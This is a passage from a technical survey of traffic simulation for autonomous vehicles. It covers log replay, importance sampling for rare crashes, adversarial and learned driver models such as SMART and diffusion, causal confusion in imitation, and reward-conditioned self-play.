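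In the highway simulations by Feng and colleagues, each lane carried about 1,360 cars an hour, or 0.38 per second. A Poisson process at that rate would make 15% of gaps longer than five seconds and 31% shorter than one second. That is too many short gaps for a single lane, where cars have length and most drivers keep some distance. A Poisson process suits light traffic better, so Feng and colleagues instead drew each gap and relative speed together from the recordings. Drawing them together matters because a 10 m gap is fairly ordinary when two cars travel at the same speed but an emergency when it is closing at 10 m/s.

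A fitted distribution can also describe a single manoeuvre. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and fitted the distribution of gaps and relative speeds at the start of a cut-in. They used this distribution to choose test cases of varying difficulty, according to how hard the tested car would have to brake compared with human drivers. The simulated car holds its speed once it begins to cut in and does not respond to the tested car.

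The same approach works for the parameters of a rule. A modeller fits the IDM to each recorded driver separately, then draws new drivers from the distribution of fitted values. These parameters must also be drawn together. If people who leave short gaps tend to brake hard, drawing gap and braking independently would create some drivers who leave short gaps and brake gently, and they would crash more often than anyone in the recordings.

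### Replacing drivers with a density

Mean-field models go further and drop individual drivers altogether. The idea comes from physics, where the pressure of a gas can be calculated without following each molecule. The classic traffic version dates from the 1950s and is due to James Lighthill, Gerald Whitham and Paul Richards. It treats traffic as a fluid with density $\rho(x,t)$, the number of cars per metre at place $x$ and time $t$:

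$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(\rho\,V(\rho)\big)=0.$$

$V(\rho)$ is the average speed at a given density, which engineers can fit to data from road detectors. The equation assumes only that cars do not appear or disappear between junctions. Mean-field games add drivers' motives. Each driver responds as well as possible to the density, and the density must be the one that results when all drivers do so. The calculation takes no more computation for a million cars than for a thousand.

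The density leaves out nearly everything the ego vehicle needs to merge. A lane that carries 1,360 cars an hour at 25 m/s has about 15 cars per kilometre, or one every 66 m on average. The ego vehicle cannot tell from this average whether there is a car 40 m behind, let alone whether its driver will brake. In the limit of very many drivers, one car has no effect on the density, so the ego vehicle cannot influence other drivers. Such models are better suited to route choice, speed limits or large fleets than to training a single car to merge.

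### Log replay and the missing reaction

Log replay keeps all the detail that a density discards. For each recorded scene, it assigns all the probability to what actually happened. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe the result as a near-perfect recreation of the data, as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded driver did. Replay is also exactly repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats reactive traffic as essential for training but tests its model in replayed traffic, so that errors in a model of other drivers don't mix with errors in the model under test.

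The trouble starts when the ego vehicle does something else. Let $x_t$ be the positions and speeds of the other cars at time $t$, and $e_t$ those of the ego vehicle. Log replay draws the others' motion from a distribution that ignores the ego vehicle's new path, while reactive traffic uses one that takes it into account at every step:

$$\underbrace{P(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}_{\text{ignores the ego vehicle}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{0:t},\,e_{0:t})}_{\text{responds to the ego vehicle}}.$$

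The distribution on the left averages over whatever the human in the ego vehicle's place did, which can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we have 1,000 recordings of the merge. In 900 of them, the slower driver stays in lane and the faster one, who has no reason to brake, drives on. In the other 100, the slower driver moves over and 90 of the faster drivers make room. The faster driver therefore closes the gap in 91% of all the recordings, but in only 10% of those in which the slower driver moves over. With the earlier rewards, moving over is worth −0.82 using the first figure and 0.8 using the second, compared with 0.5 for waiting, so the first figure favors waiting and the second favors moving over.

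Even the 10% may be too optimistic. The 100 drivers who moved over probably did so when the other driver seemed willing to let them in. A policy that moves over at every opportunity would meet less willing drivers, and counting outcomes cannot correct for this unless the recordings include whatever those 100 drivers noticed.

### A follower who drives through the ego vehicle

If the policy changes lanes during a replay of one of the 900 recordings in which the slower driver stayed in lane, the replayed car still continues at its recorded 25 m/s. After 8 seconds it reaches the ego vehicle's rear bumper, and it would pass through the vehicle if the simulator did not stop the run and record a collision. The policy gets −1 even though a real driver could have avoided the collision by braking gently.

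After enough of these collisions, the policy learns to move over only when it can reach the other car's speed before the gap closes. Otherwise it waits, even where almost any human driver would have made room. Replay can also teach the policy not to brake, as in the earlier yellow-light example, because a replayed car may hit an ego vehicle that slows down sooner than the recorded driver did.

In tests, the same fault can lead to the wrong driver being blamed for a collision. *SimNet* (2021) evaluated one planner in replayed traffic and in traffic controlled by a neural network trained on recordings. Rear collisions fell from 60 in replay to 2 with the network, but cases where the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124, a larger increase than the drop in collisions could explain. Replay had hidden this passivity because the surrounding cars moved off on schedule whether or not the planner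 did.

*AETHER* (2026) found a similar pattern with four planners. In replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into an ego vehicle that had left its recorded path. Of these collisions, 98% were from behind, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. Reactive traffic reduced these collisions from 195 to 9 in 656 matched runs. Collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly, and the planners ranked the same in both kinds of traffic. Replay may therefore be good enough for comparing planners even when its collision count is badly wrong. *AETHER* did not test whether its reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

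There is less evidence about policies trained in replayed traffic. Kothari, Perone and colleagues (2021), in *DriverGym*, trained one for 12 million steps and tested it on 100 recorded scenes. It averaged 27 rear collisions, compared with 7 for the better of two imitation-learning policies, but had fewer front and side collisions. They attribute the rear collisions to passive driving. That fits the argument above, but the reward measured only distance from the recorded human's path, so the policy cannot have learned to be passive from collision penalties.

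### Thirty crashes

Traffic that responds to the ego vehicle removes these false collisions, but real ones are so rare that measuring them takes an enormous amount of driving. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls this rarity the root cause of the safety problem in developing self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues wanted to know a car's crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. If a test ends in a crash with a small probability $p$, the number of tests this takes is about

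$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2\frac{1}{p}\approx\frac{30}{p}.$$

The car has to crash about 30 times. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to the 2023 paper. An equally safe car would have to drive about 16 million miles in simulation to crash that often, and the developer would need to start again after every significant change to the software.

### Importance sampling

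Importance sampling reduces the mileage needed for testing by making dangerous behaviour more common and then correcting the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose the driver behind speeds up aggressively in one merge out of 10,000, and the ego vehicle crashes in one in ten of those merges and in no others. The crash rate is then one in 100,000, so plain sampling takes about 3 million merges to produce 30 crashes.

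The simulator can instead make the driver speed up in half of all merges. This is 5,000 times too often, so each crash counts as only $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$ of a crash. In 1,000 merges, the driver speeds up about 500 times and the ego vehicle crashes about 50 times, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{50\times 0.0002}{1000}=0.00001.$$

This is the correct rate, and about 570 merges are enough for the precision that took 3 million before.

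The saving depends on knowing which merges are dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle also crashes in one out of every 100,000 merges in which the driver behind behaves normally, perhaps because of a software fault. This would double the true crash rate. But only about 285 of the 570 merges include a normal driver, so there is a 99.7% chance that the fault causes no crash in the test. The test would then report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

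Long drives with many cars cause another difficulty. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every step,

$$W=\prod_{t}\frac{P(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $P$ is the natural probability of what the other drivers did and $q$ the probability in the altered traffic. If the simulator doubles the probability of the chosen action at each of 40 steps, the weight falls to about one in a trillion. Other drives keep much larger weights, and a handful of them decide the estimate.

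In 2021, Feng and colleagues avoided this by changing very few of the other drivers' actions. At each step, their program multiplied the natural probability of each nearby driver's possible actions by the estimated chance that the action would lead to a crash. It made only the driver with the highest total more dangerous and let the others drive naturally. This changed fewer than 2% of nearby drivers' actions and cut the number of tests by a factor of about 500 for one simulated car and 6,000 for another. To estimate the chance of a crash, the program predicted the tested car's reactions using the IDM and MOBIL. These predictions affect how quickly the test works, but the weights still correct the result.

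### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2023 paper replaced part of this hand-built method with a neural network that learns how often the most dangerous driver should attack. The network loses reward for crashes with large weights, because they make the estimate noisy. But most drives contain no crash, so they give the network nothing to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described the same problem for rare penalties.

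Feng and colleagues solved it by deleting the uneventful parts of each drive. They call a state uncritical if no action there changes the expected return, so that every action has the same value $v(s)$. Such a state contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average:

$$\sum_u \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(u\mid s)\,v(s)=v(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_u\pi_\theta(u\mid s)=v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Steps outside critical states add noise to the gradient, so removing them reduces its scatter without changing its average. In a simpler experiment, a network controlled eight cars and earned reward only for making the tested car crash. The dense method discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The program identifies critical states by estimating whether a crash is possible in the next second or so, and the average gradient is guaranteed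 to stay the same only if the program doesn't miss any of these states.

When the network gathered training data with the policy it was learning, it could improve its reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate, which made the finished test underestimate the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore gathered the data with a fixed policy that attacked with a probability of 1% at critical moments.

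The natural traffic came from the same two Michigan projects as before. The table shows how many tests it took to reach the 30% precision.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Learned test traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
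| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

A real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on empty test tracks and reacted to virtual traffic. To keep the tests manageable, the researchers simplified the traffic by having the other cars follow randomised versions of the IDM and MOBIL. The 156 tests therefore estimated how often Autoware would crash among cars that follow hand-written rules.

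Feng and colleagues call all these estimates unbiased, meaning that the accelerated test gives, on average, the same crash rate as their simulated natural traffic. If the simulated traffic differs from real traffic, the accelerated test reproduces any resulting error in the crash rate.

### Getting the crash rate right

Yan and colleagues addressed that weakness the same year. They studied a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors tracked every vehicle and five years of police reports showed how often people crashed. They trained a neural network on the recordings to control simulated drivers. On its own, the network caused far too many crashes because the recordings contained so few dangerous moments. They added a second network that steers cars out of conflicts, and let a conflict go ahead only with a certain probability.

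In about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was $1.25\times10^{-4}$ per kilometre, compared with $1.21\times10^{-4}$ at the real roundabout. The researchers adjusted the probability of letting conflicts go ahead until the crash statistics fitted, so this agreement is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than the close match in near misses. Yan and colleagues intended the method to supply the natural traffic for accelerated tests like those of Feng and colleagues, not to speed up testing itself.

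The group has since combined the two ideas in *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source simulator, and in a proposal for independent safety tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) accepts that traffic modelled on recordings may have the wrong crash rate. Its simulated drivers are therefore programmed to make mistakes, such as failing to notice one of the six nearest cars for a while. The researchers adjust the frequency of each mistake until the mix of crashes resembles official statistics. The simulated crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, against a real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. The most dangerous behaviour in this statistical traffic therefore comes from an expert's account of human error, and crash statistics determine only how often it occurs.

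Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test a newer version of Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. They estimated that it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Plain sampling would need only about 10,000 miles to measure that rate, but 10 million miles to measure a human-level rate with the same precision, so acceleration becomes essential only as a car approaches human performance. The test also revealed faults that nobody had thought to look for. In one, a car edging into a small roundabout made Autoware replan its path and then get stuck.

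### Adversarial traffic

If the goal is only to find faults, the weights are unnecessary and the other drivers can try to cause a crash. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first trained an ego vehicle among IDM drivers. They then trained an attacker that earned 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashed, 0.5 if both did, and −1 if only the attacker did. Finally, they trained a new ego vehicle among attackers. Over 100 runs in adversarial traffic, the new vehicle earned more reward and lasted longer than the original.

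A crash in adversarial traffic shows that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. In the 2023 highway experiment by Feng and colleagues, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the learned test traffic and in 0.000016% of runs in natural traffic. Without weights to correct for this difference, the test would have overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. Calculating these weights requires a natural distribution to compare with the attacker's behavior, so the correction is impossible without one.

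*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tries to keep its attacks believable by penalising traffic that strays too far from normal driving. The penalty rules out absurd attacks, but the designer chooses its size, which affects how often the tested car crashes. The crash rate is therefore not an estimate of the rate on real roads. The paper notes that methods for estimating rare events have a weakness too, since they often rely on simplified models of traffic.

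Adversarial traffic can also distort what a policy learns. If the driver behind always closes the gap, the ego vehicle learns never to move over. Designers can mix attackers with ordinary drivers, but they then have to choose the proportions. Importance weights could in principle correct the training as they correct the test, so that a policy practises emergencies often without learning to drive as if they were common. Feng and colleagues suggested using the near misses they generated to speed up training, but left this for future work.

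## Driver models learned from recorded driving

A table of counts can't adequately describe a busy merge because too many combinations of gaps and speeds have no recorded examples, and the table doesn't use data from similar combinations to fill them in. A neural network can, because it treats similar situations alike. Researchers train the network on recorded driving and then use it to control the other cars in simulation, querying it at every time step so that those cars respond to the ego vehicle. The network can also take each driver's recent motion into account, so a simulated driver who has refused to make room for two seconds can keep refusing.

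### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to fit such a network is behaviour cloning, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as the most widely used form of imitation learning. Every moment in the recordings becomes an exercise with a known answer, where $s_i$ is the situation and $a_i$ is what the human driver did. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

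A moment contributes 0.69 to the sum if the network gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match how often drivers take each action. If the network had a separate adjustable probability for every situation and action, minimising this loss would reproduce the table of counts exactly.

### Small errors that grow

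Cloning trains the network only on situations that human drivers reached, but in simulation the network's own actions determine what it faces next. Its own driving can therefore cause a distribution shift, known as compounding error. Suppose a cloned driver at 25 m/s on a straight road steers half a degree off course. The car drifts sideways at 0.22 m/s, and in a lane 3.7 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide reaches the marking in a little over four seconds. Most people would have corrected the steering well before that, so the recordings contain few cars in this position, and the network's next action is likely to be worse than its last.

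A simple calculation shows how quickly it can grow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a mistake at each step in a familiar situation. A driver who recovers at once makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes in $T$ steps, on average. If the first mistake instead leaves the driver lost for the rest of the run, the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon T^2.$$

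With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and ten steps per second, a ten-second run contains 0.1 bad steps in the first case and about 5 in the second. Doubling the run's length roughly quadruples the second figure. Most networks can recover from some mistakes, so they fall in between. When a network drives all the cars, though, one car's mistake also puts its neighbours in unfamiliar situations.

### Adversarial imitation

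An early remedy came from Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their method trains two networks. One is the policy that drives. The other, the discriminator, receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from a human driver. The policy's reward is

$$\tilde r=-\log(1-D),$$

which is 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1, 0.7 when it is 0.5 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn more over a whole drive, the discriminator trains on the new drives, and the cycle repeats. A car drifting towards the lane marking earns little, because people seldom drive there, and earns more once it steers back. Cloning provides no such signal.

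Kuefler and colleagues used 45 minutes of recordings from each of US 101 and I-80, the same highways as in Albaba and Yildiz's test. They trained cloned and adversarial policies, each with and without a memory of earlier moments. Each policy received 51 numbers: eight about the car and its lane, the distance and closing speed along each of 20 beams around the car, and three flags for colliding, leaving the road and reversing. It chose an acceleration and a turn rate ten times a second. The baselines were a fixed normal distribution of actions, an older cloning method called mixture regression, and the IDM with MOBIL plus a little noise. Each model drove one car through 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times each. The other cars followed their recorded paths but braked if they were about to hit the tested car from behind.

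Cloning stayed closest to the recorded paths for about the first two seconds, but then its errors grew, and only the adversarial and hand-written drivers stayed on the road for long. The adversarial policy with memory came closest to the human rate of lane changes, although it rarely braked hard and its steering wobbled slightly on straight roads. The hand-written driver kept to the centre of its lane, about half a metre from where people drove. It also collided about as often as the adversarial policy with memory, even though its rules should prevent collisions. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the surrounding cars did not react fully, so these collision rates are poor evidence about either driver.

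The rules of the experiment may also have helped the adversarial policies stay on the road. The policies' reward was never negative, and a run ended as soon as the car crashed or left the road. A car that left the road could earn no more reward, so the policies had an incentive to stay on the road even if they imitated human steering poorly.

### Penalties written by hand

An adversarial policy that drives well among replayed cars does worse when copies of it control many cars, because each copy then meets other imperfect drivers. A later method, PS-GAIL, trains many cars at once with a shared policy, but its cars still collided, left the road and braked hard too often. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) added expert knowledge to reduce these errors. It subtracted a penalty $R$ from the imitation reward for a collision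 or for driving at least 10 cm off the road, and $R/2$ for braking at 3 m/s² or harder. If several penalties applied, only the largest counted. The researchers tried values of $R$ up to 5,000 and settled on 2,000. In a smoother version with $R$ at 1,000, the penalties for leaving the road and braking hard grew gradually, starting half a metre from the road's edge and at a deceleration of 2 m/s².

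Training used the first 15 minutes of the US 101 recordings, and testing used the other 30, with the model replacing 100 cars at a time for 20 seconds. Collisions, off-road driving and hard braking all fell compared with PS-GAIL, as expected, since the reward penalises them. The cars also stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds, and their lane changes and time gaps became more like those of human drivers. These improvements are more impressive because no penalty covered them. They probably occurred because a car that stays on the road also stays in situations that the recordings cover.

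Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the method still converges on human behaviour when the penalties are added, provided that people never do what is penalised. People almost never drive off the road, but they do sometimes brake hard. In the merge, the braking penalty discourages the model from reacting like a startled driver, a reaction the ego vehicle may need to practise responding to.

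*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, 2024) measured what such a repair can make worse. The study used 16 hours of recordings from German highway entries and exits, where merging is common, to train similar networks in several ways. Each network then drove all the cars, about 26 per scene, for up to ten seconds. In the table, "whole-drive imitation" means the algorithm traces a position error late in a drive back to the earlier actions that caused it.

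| Training | Cars that collided | Time off the road | Average position error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (IDM and MOBIL) | 0.80% | 0.00% | 5.3 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.2 m |
| Whole-drive imitation | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.3 m |
| Whole-drive imitation and discriminator | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.9 m |
| The same with a collision penalty | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.5 m |

Training on whole drives removed most of the damage from compounding error. Adding a collision penalty then more than halved the remaining collisions, but it almost quadrupled the time off the road and made the accelerations less human. The penalty did not apply to leaving the road, so a car could avoid it by swerving off. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had penalised both. An expert who corrects a learned model with penalties has to anticipate how each one will change the model's behaviour.

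### SMART: traffic as a sequence of tokens

More recent models use the same method as language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats short pieces of movement as tokens.

1. **Build a vocabulary.** They cut recorded paths into half-second pieces, group similar pieces and keep a representative of each group. The public version has 2,048 motion tokens, according to Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*.
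2. **Translate the recordings.** For each half second, the program picks the token that ends closest to the car's real position. It starts from where the previous token left the car, so rounding errors do not add up. It also divides the map into pieces at most 5 m long.
3. **Train the network.** For each road user, the network combines that road user's past tokens with nearby pieces of the map and the motion of others within 50 m. It outputs a probability for every token, and training minimises the cloning loss with tokens as the actions.
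4. **Drive.** The program draws a token for every road user, moves them all and feeds the new positions back into the network. Sixteen rounds produce eight seconds of traffic.

The probability of a whole scene is therefore

$$P=\prod_{t}\prod_{i}\pi_\theta\big(k_t^i\mid \text{everyone's past},\ \text{map}\big),$$

where $k_t^i$ is road user $i$'s token at step $t$. Everyone chooses at the same moment, so two drivers can both decide to go first and discover the conflict half a second later. Tokens also let the network divide its probability between braking and accelerating. A network that predicted only the average acceleration might hold its speed, which perhaps no driver would do.

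Wu and colleagues sometimes replace a token with a nearby one during training to prepare their network, SMART, for its own errors. This helps little with compounding error, because the random replacements do not resemble SMART's actual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues turned off this step because it lowered SMART's realism score on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company.

Modeling the merge requires a fine vocabulary. At 25 m/s, a car covers 12.5 m in half a second. Gentle braking at 0.31 m/s² shortens that distance by 4 cm, while the IDM's braking at 4.6 m/s² shortens it by 58 cm. The 2,048 tokens also have to cover other speeds and turns, so rounding could hide gentle braking for a step or two. Zhang and colleagues got more realistic speeds and accelerations by rebuilding the vocabulary from more recorded paths.

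Rare behaviour can disappear too. One model entered in Waymo's traffic simulation contest drew only from the 48 most likely tokens at each step. This prevents strange movements, but it also rules out a late, hard stop that ranks 49th or lower.

### Diffusion: recovering traffic from noise

Diffusion models generate a stretch of future traffic as a whole. In training, the program takes the recorded future $x$ of all the cars and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

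$$z=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

$z$ is almost the recording when $\alpha$ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when $\alpha$ is close to 0. The network receives $z$, the map and the cars' past motion, and learns to recover $x$. To generate new traffic, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate a clean future, adds back a smaller amount of noise, and repeats the last two steps.

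Standard versions use the same noise level for the whole scene and are slow because they need many rounds. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives every car its own noise level at every moment and can finish in one round or a few. It outputs accelerations and turn rates, which a motion formula converts into positions, so it does not have to round movements to a vocabulary. In simulation, the cars follow only a short part of the predicted future before the program queries the network again, so the traffic can react to the ego vehicle only as often as the program repeats the query.

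A single round has a weakness in the merge because the network learns by minimising squared error, which favours the average of the possible futures. If half the drivers would brake at 1 m/s² and half would accelerate at 1 m/s², the average is a driver who holds a constant speed, which none of them would do. With extra rounds, the model can settle on one of the two. Huang and colleagues argue that the surrounding traffic largely determines what each car does, so one round can be enough. That is plausible on an open road, but less so when two cars reach a merge point together and either could go first.

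### Fine-tuning in closed loop

Most of these models are still trained first on recorded situations, and researchers now add a second stage in which the model drives. It is difficult to tell the model what it should have done in this stage. If the recorded driver turned left but the model goes straight on, steering back to the recorded path would mean cutting across the junction, so that path is no longer a sensible target.

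Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the model close to the recording. Every half second, the program picks, from each car's 32 most likely tokens, the one that would put the car nearest its recorded position. It then trains the network to choose whichever token in the full vocabulary would best return the car to its recorded path. This trains the network to recover from mistakes it might plausibly make. When they instead drew from the most likely tokens at random, fine-tuning made the traffic much less realistic.

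The method raised SMART's realism score from 0.7591 to 0.7702, but careful tuning of ordinary cloning reached 0.7671, so the new method accounts for little more than a quarter of the gain. The benefit was clearer in a separate test where a network drove only the ego vehicle, whose collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%.

Others fine-tune with reinforcement learning. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, reject distance from the recorded path as a reward, because a driver in a simulated emergency should not swerve back to where a real driver happened to be. They reward the realism score itself. That score, $S$, describes a group of simulated runs, so they calculate how much each run contributed by leaving it out:

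$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}-S_{-i},$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the score without run $i$. If the score drops when run $i$ is missing, that run earns a positive reward. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also reward realism, but train on recordings both before and after, because reinforcement learning can make the network forget some of what it learned from people. Each method raised SMART's score by about 0.004.

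Hand-written penalties were less useful at this stage than in 2019. When Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, realism fell slightly. Some researchers still use such rewards. The 2026 paper *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* compares its results with R1Sim, a model fine-tuned with handcrafted rewards. The realism score also involves expert judgement, because someone has to choose its weights. In the 2025 version that Pei and colleagues describe, collisions and leaving the road account for half of the total weight.

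### Twenty similar merges

Suppose the recordings contain 20 merges like the one in the running example, and the driver behind closed the gap in two of them. The estimated probability of closing the gap is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. That interval includes 25%, the break-even point between moving over and waiting with the earlier rewards, so 20 merges are too few to show which action is better.

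A neural network can do better by learning from thousands of similar merges, but only if it learns which features of a merge affect the driver behind. The cloning loss, however, rewards the use of anything that helps predict the driver's action, whether or not it influenced the driver.

### What accompanies braking and what causes it

The best predictor of braking is often that the driver is already braking. Suppose drivers brake 10% of the time, for three seconds at a time. In 1,000 half-second steps, they brake in 100, and they start and stop braking about 17 times each. A model that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at those starts and stops, so it is right about 97% of the time. But it would never start braking, so it would hit the merging car.

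When Kuefler and colleagues included a car's previous action among the inputs, their policies relied on it too heavily and neglected the road and the other cars. Replacing the previous action with random noise early in training did not solve the problem, so they removed it from the inputs. SMART receives every car's past tokens, which contain much the same information. With enough data, a network can learn to use both the past motion and the gap ahead. However, the past motion explains most of the recorded steps, while the gap matters most in the few steps where braking begins.

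Machine learning researchers call this causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a network that can see the brake light on a car's dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, although the light comes on because the driver is braking.

A neural network also inherits a problem from the counts, because people tend to merge in front of drivers who seem willing to let them in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drivers are willing and close the gap 5% of the time, while the other half close it 70% of the time. If people pick a willing driver in nine merges out of ten, the recordings show drivers closing the gap in

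$$0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.70=11.5\%$$

of merges. A policy in training that moves over without regard to who is behind would meet both kinds equally often, and on a real road they would close the gap in

$$0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.70=37.5\%$$

of cases. A model that reproduces the recordings perfectly would still teach this policy to move over, with an expected reward of 0.77. On the road, moving over would earn it 0.25, and waiting would have earned 0.5.

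A model can learn to treat a slight slowing by the driver behind as a sign of willingness. But SMART cannot detect a flash of the headlights or a nod, because it describes a car only by its position, heading and size.

Diffusion models can make the error worse. A user of MDG can fix the ego vehicle's future path and have the model generate the paths of the other vehicles. If the fixed path includes a merge, the model produces drivers like those in recorded merges, most of whom were willing to let the merging car in. The planned merge therefore seems to make the driver behind cooperative before the ego vehicle has moved.

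### Attempts to learn the right response

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input, as Kuefler and colleagues did, but past motion is also useful because it shows whether a driver is impatient or has begun to yield. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy to work with many subsets of the inputs. They then found the right subset by running the policy and observing its reward, or by asking an expert about a few situations.

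Ahmadi and colleagues argue that training in closed loop is necessary to avoid causal confusion. It should expose a model that only repeats its last action, because that model soon hits something. It is less likely to correct a model that brakes at 4.6 m/s² where a person would brake at 0.31 m/s², since either rate avoids the collision. During fine-tuning, the same network drives all the cars, so the driver behind meets merging cars that behave much like people and gets little practice with a half-trained policy that pulls out 5 m ahead.

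The direct way to learn how drivers respond to an unusual merge is to perform one and observe them. Rahmani and colleagues list "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address. For the merge, meeting this requirement would mean randomizing when the ego vehicle moves over, so that the drivers behind it are not mostly those willing to let it in. This would be dangerous on a highway but is safe in linked driving simulators. However, the merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues had only nine pairs of drivers, while Waymo's training set has about 487,000 recorded scenes.

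## Other drivers produced by self-play

Recordings contain few cases of a car pulling out 5 m ahead of another, so they provide little data for fitting a model of how drivers respond. Self-play generates such cases in the simulator. Copies of the policy being trained drive the other cars, so each car learns while serving as traffic for the others. Early in training, the copies swerve, stop and pull out without warning, and a copy that avoids its neighbours earns more reward than one that hits them. The other cars drive more competently as the policy improves.

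At its strongest, the argument is that developers need neither recordings of drivers nor rules for them. The traffic reacts to anything the ego vehicle does, including manoeuvres that no person has tried. Self-play also avoids the selection problem in recorded merges, because a copy learns to deal with any car that pulls out, not only those whose drivers chose their moment well. The 2016 double-merge demonstration used self-play, but its cars first learned from recordings and then trained in alternating groups. Newer systems usually start from random behaviour and train all the cars at once.

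### One network, many drivers

If every car ran the same program for the same reward, the traffic would be uniform, and Lin and colleagues showed how badly a policy trained among identical drivers copes with varied ones. Self-play systems therefore combine two techniques. With parameter sharing, a single neural network controls every car. With reward conditioning, the network also receives the weights that make up the reward of the car it is controlling. For car $i$, with observation $o_i$ and weights $c_i$,

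$$a_i\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid o_i,c_i),\qquad r_i=\sum_k c_{i,k}\,f_k(s,a_i),$$

where each $f_k$ measures one thing that matters to a driver, such as a collision or progress towards a destination. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Before a drive begins, the program draws a separate set of weights for every car. One car may lose a lot of reward for a collision and another very little.
2. At each time step, the network receives each car's view of the road and that car's own weights. It does not receive the weights of the surrounding cars.
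3. The network chooses an action for every car, and the simulator moves them all.
4. Each car earns a reward calculated with its own weights.
5. The learning algorithm pools the experience of all the cars and updates the one set of parameters $\theta$.

A hundred cars provide a hundred drivers' worth of experience at once. After training, an engineer can make a car more cautious by changing its weights, without retraining it.

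*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives its drivers widely varying penalties for crashing. The penalty for a collision at speed $v$ is $c\,(1+0.1v)$, with $c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25. At 25 m/s, a driver with $c=0.9$ loses 3.15 in a crash, more than the reward for twelve waypoints, while a driver with $c=0.05$ loses 0.175, less than the reward for one. About 7% of the drivers have a $c$ low enough that a single waypoint outweighs a crash at that speed.

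Sisask and colleagues checked whether drivers with different weights behaved differently. In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with $c$ below 0.1, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. Drivers with very low weights for leaving the road did so more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference.

### The expert knowledge that remains

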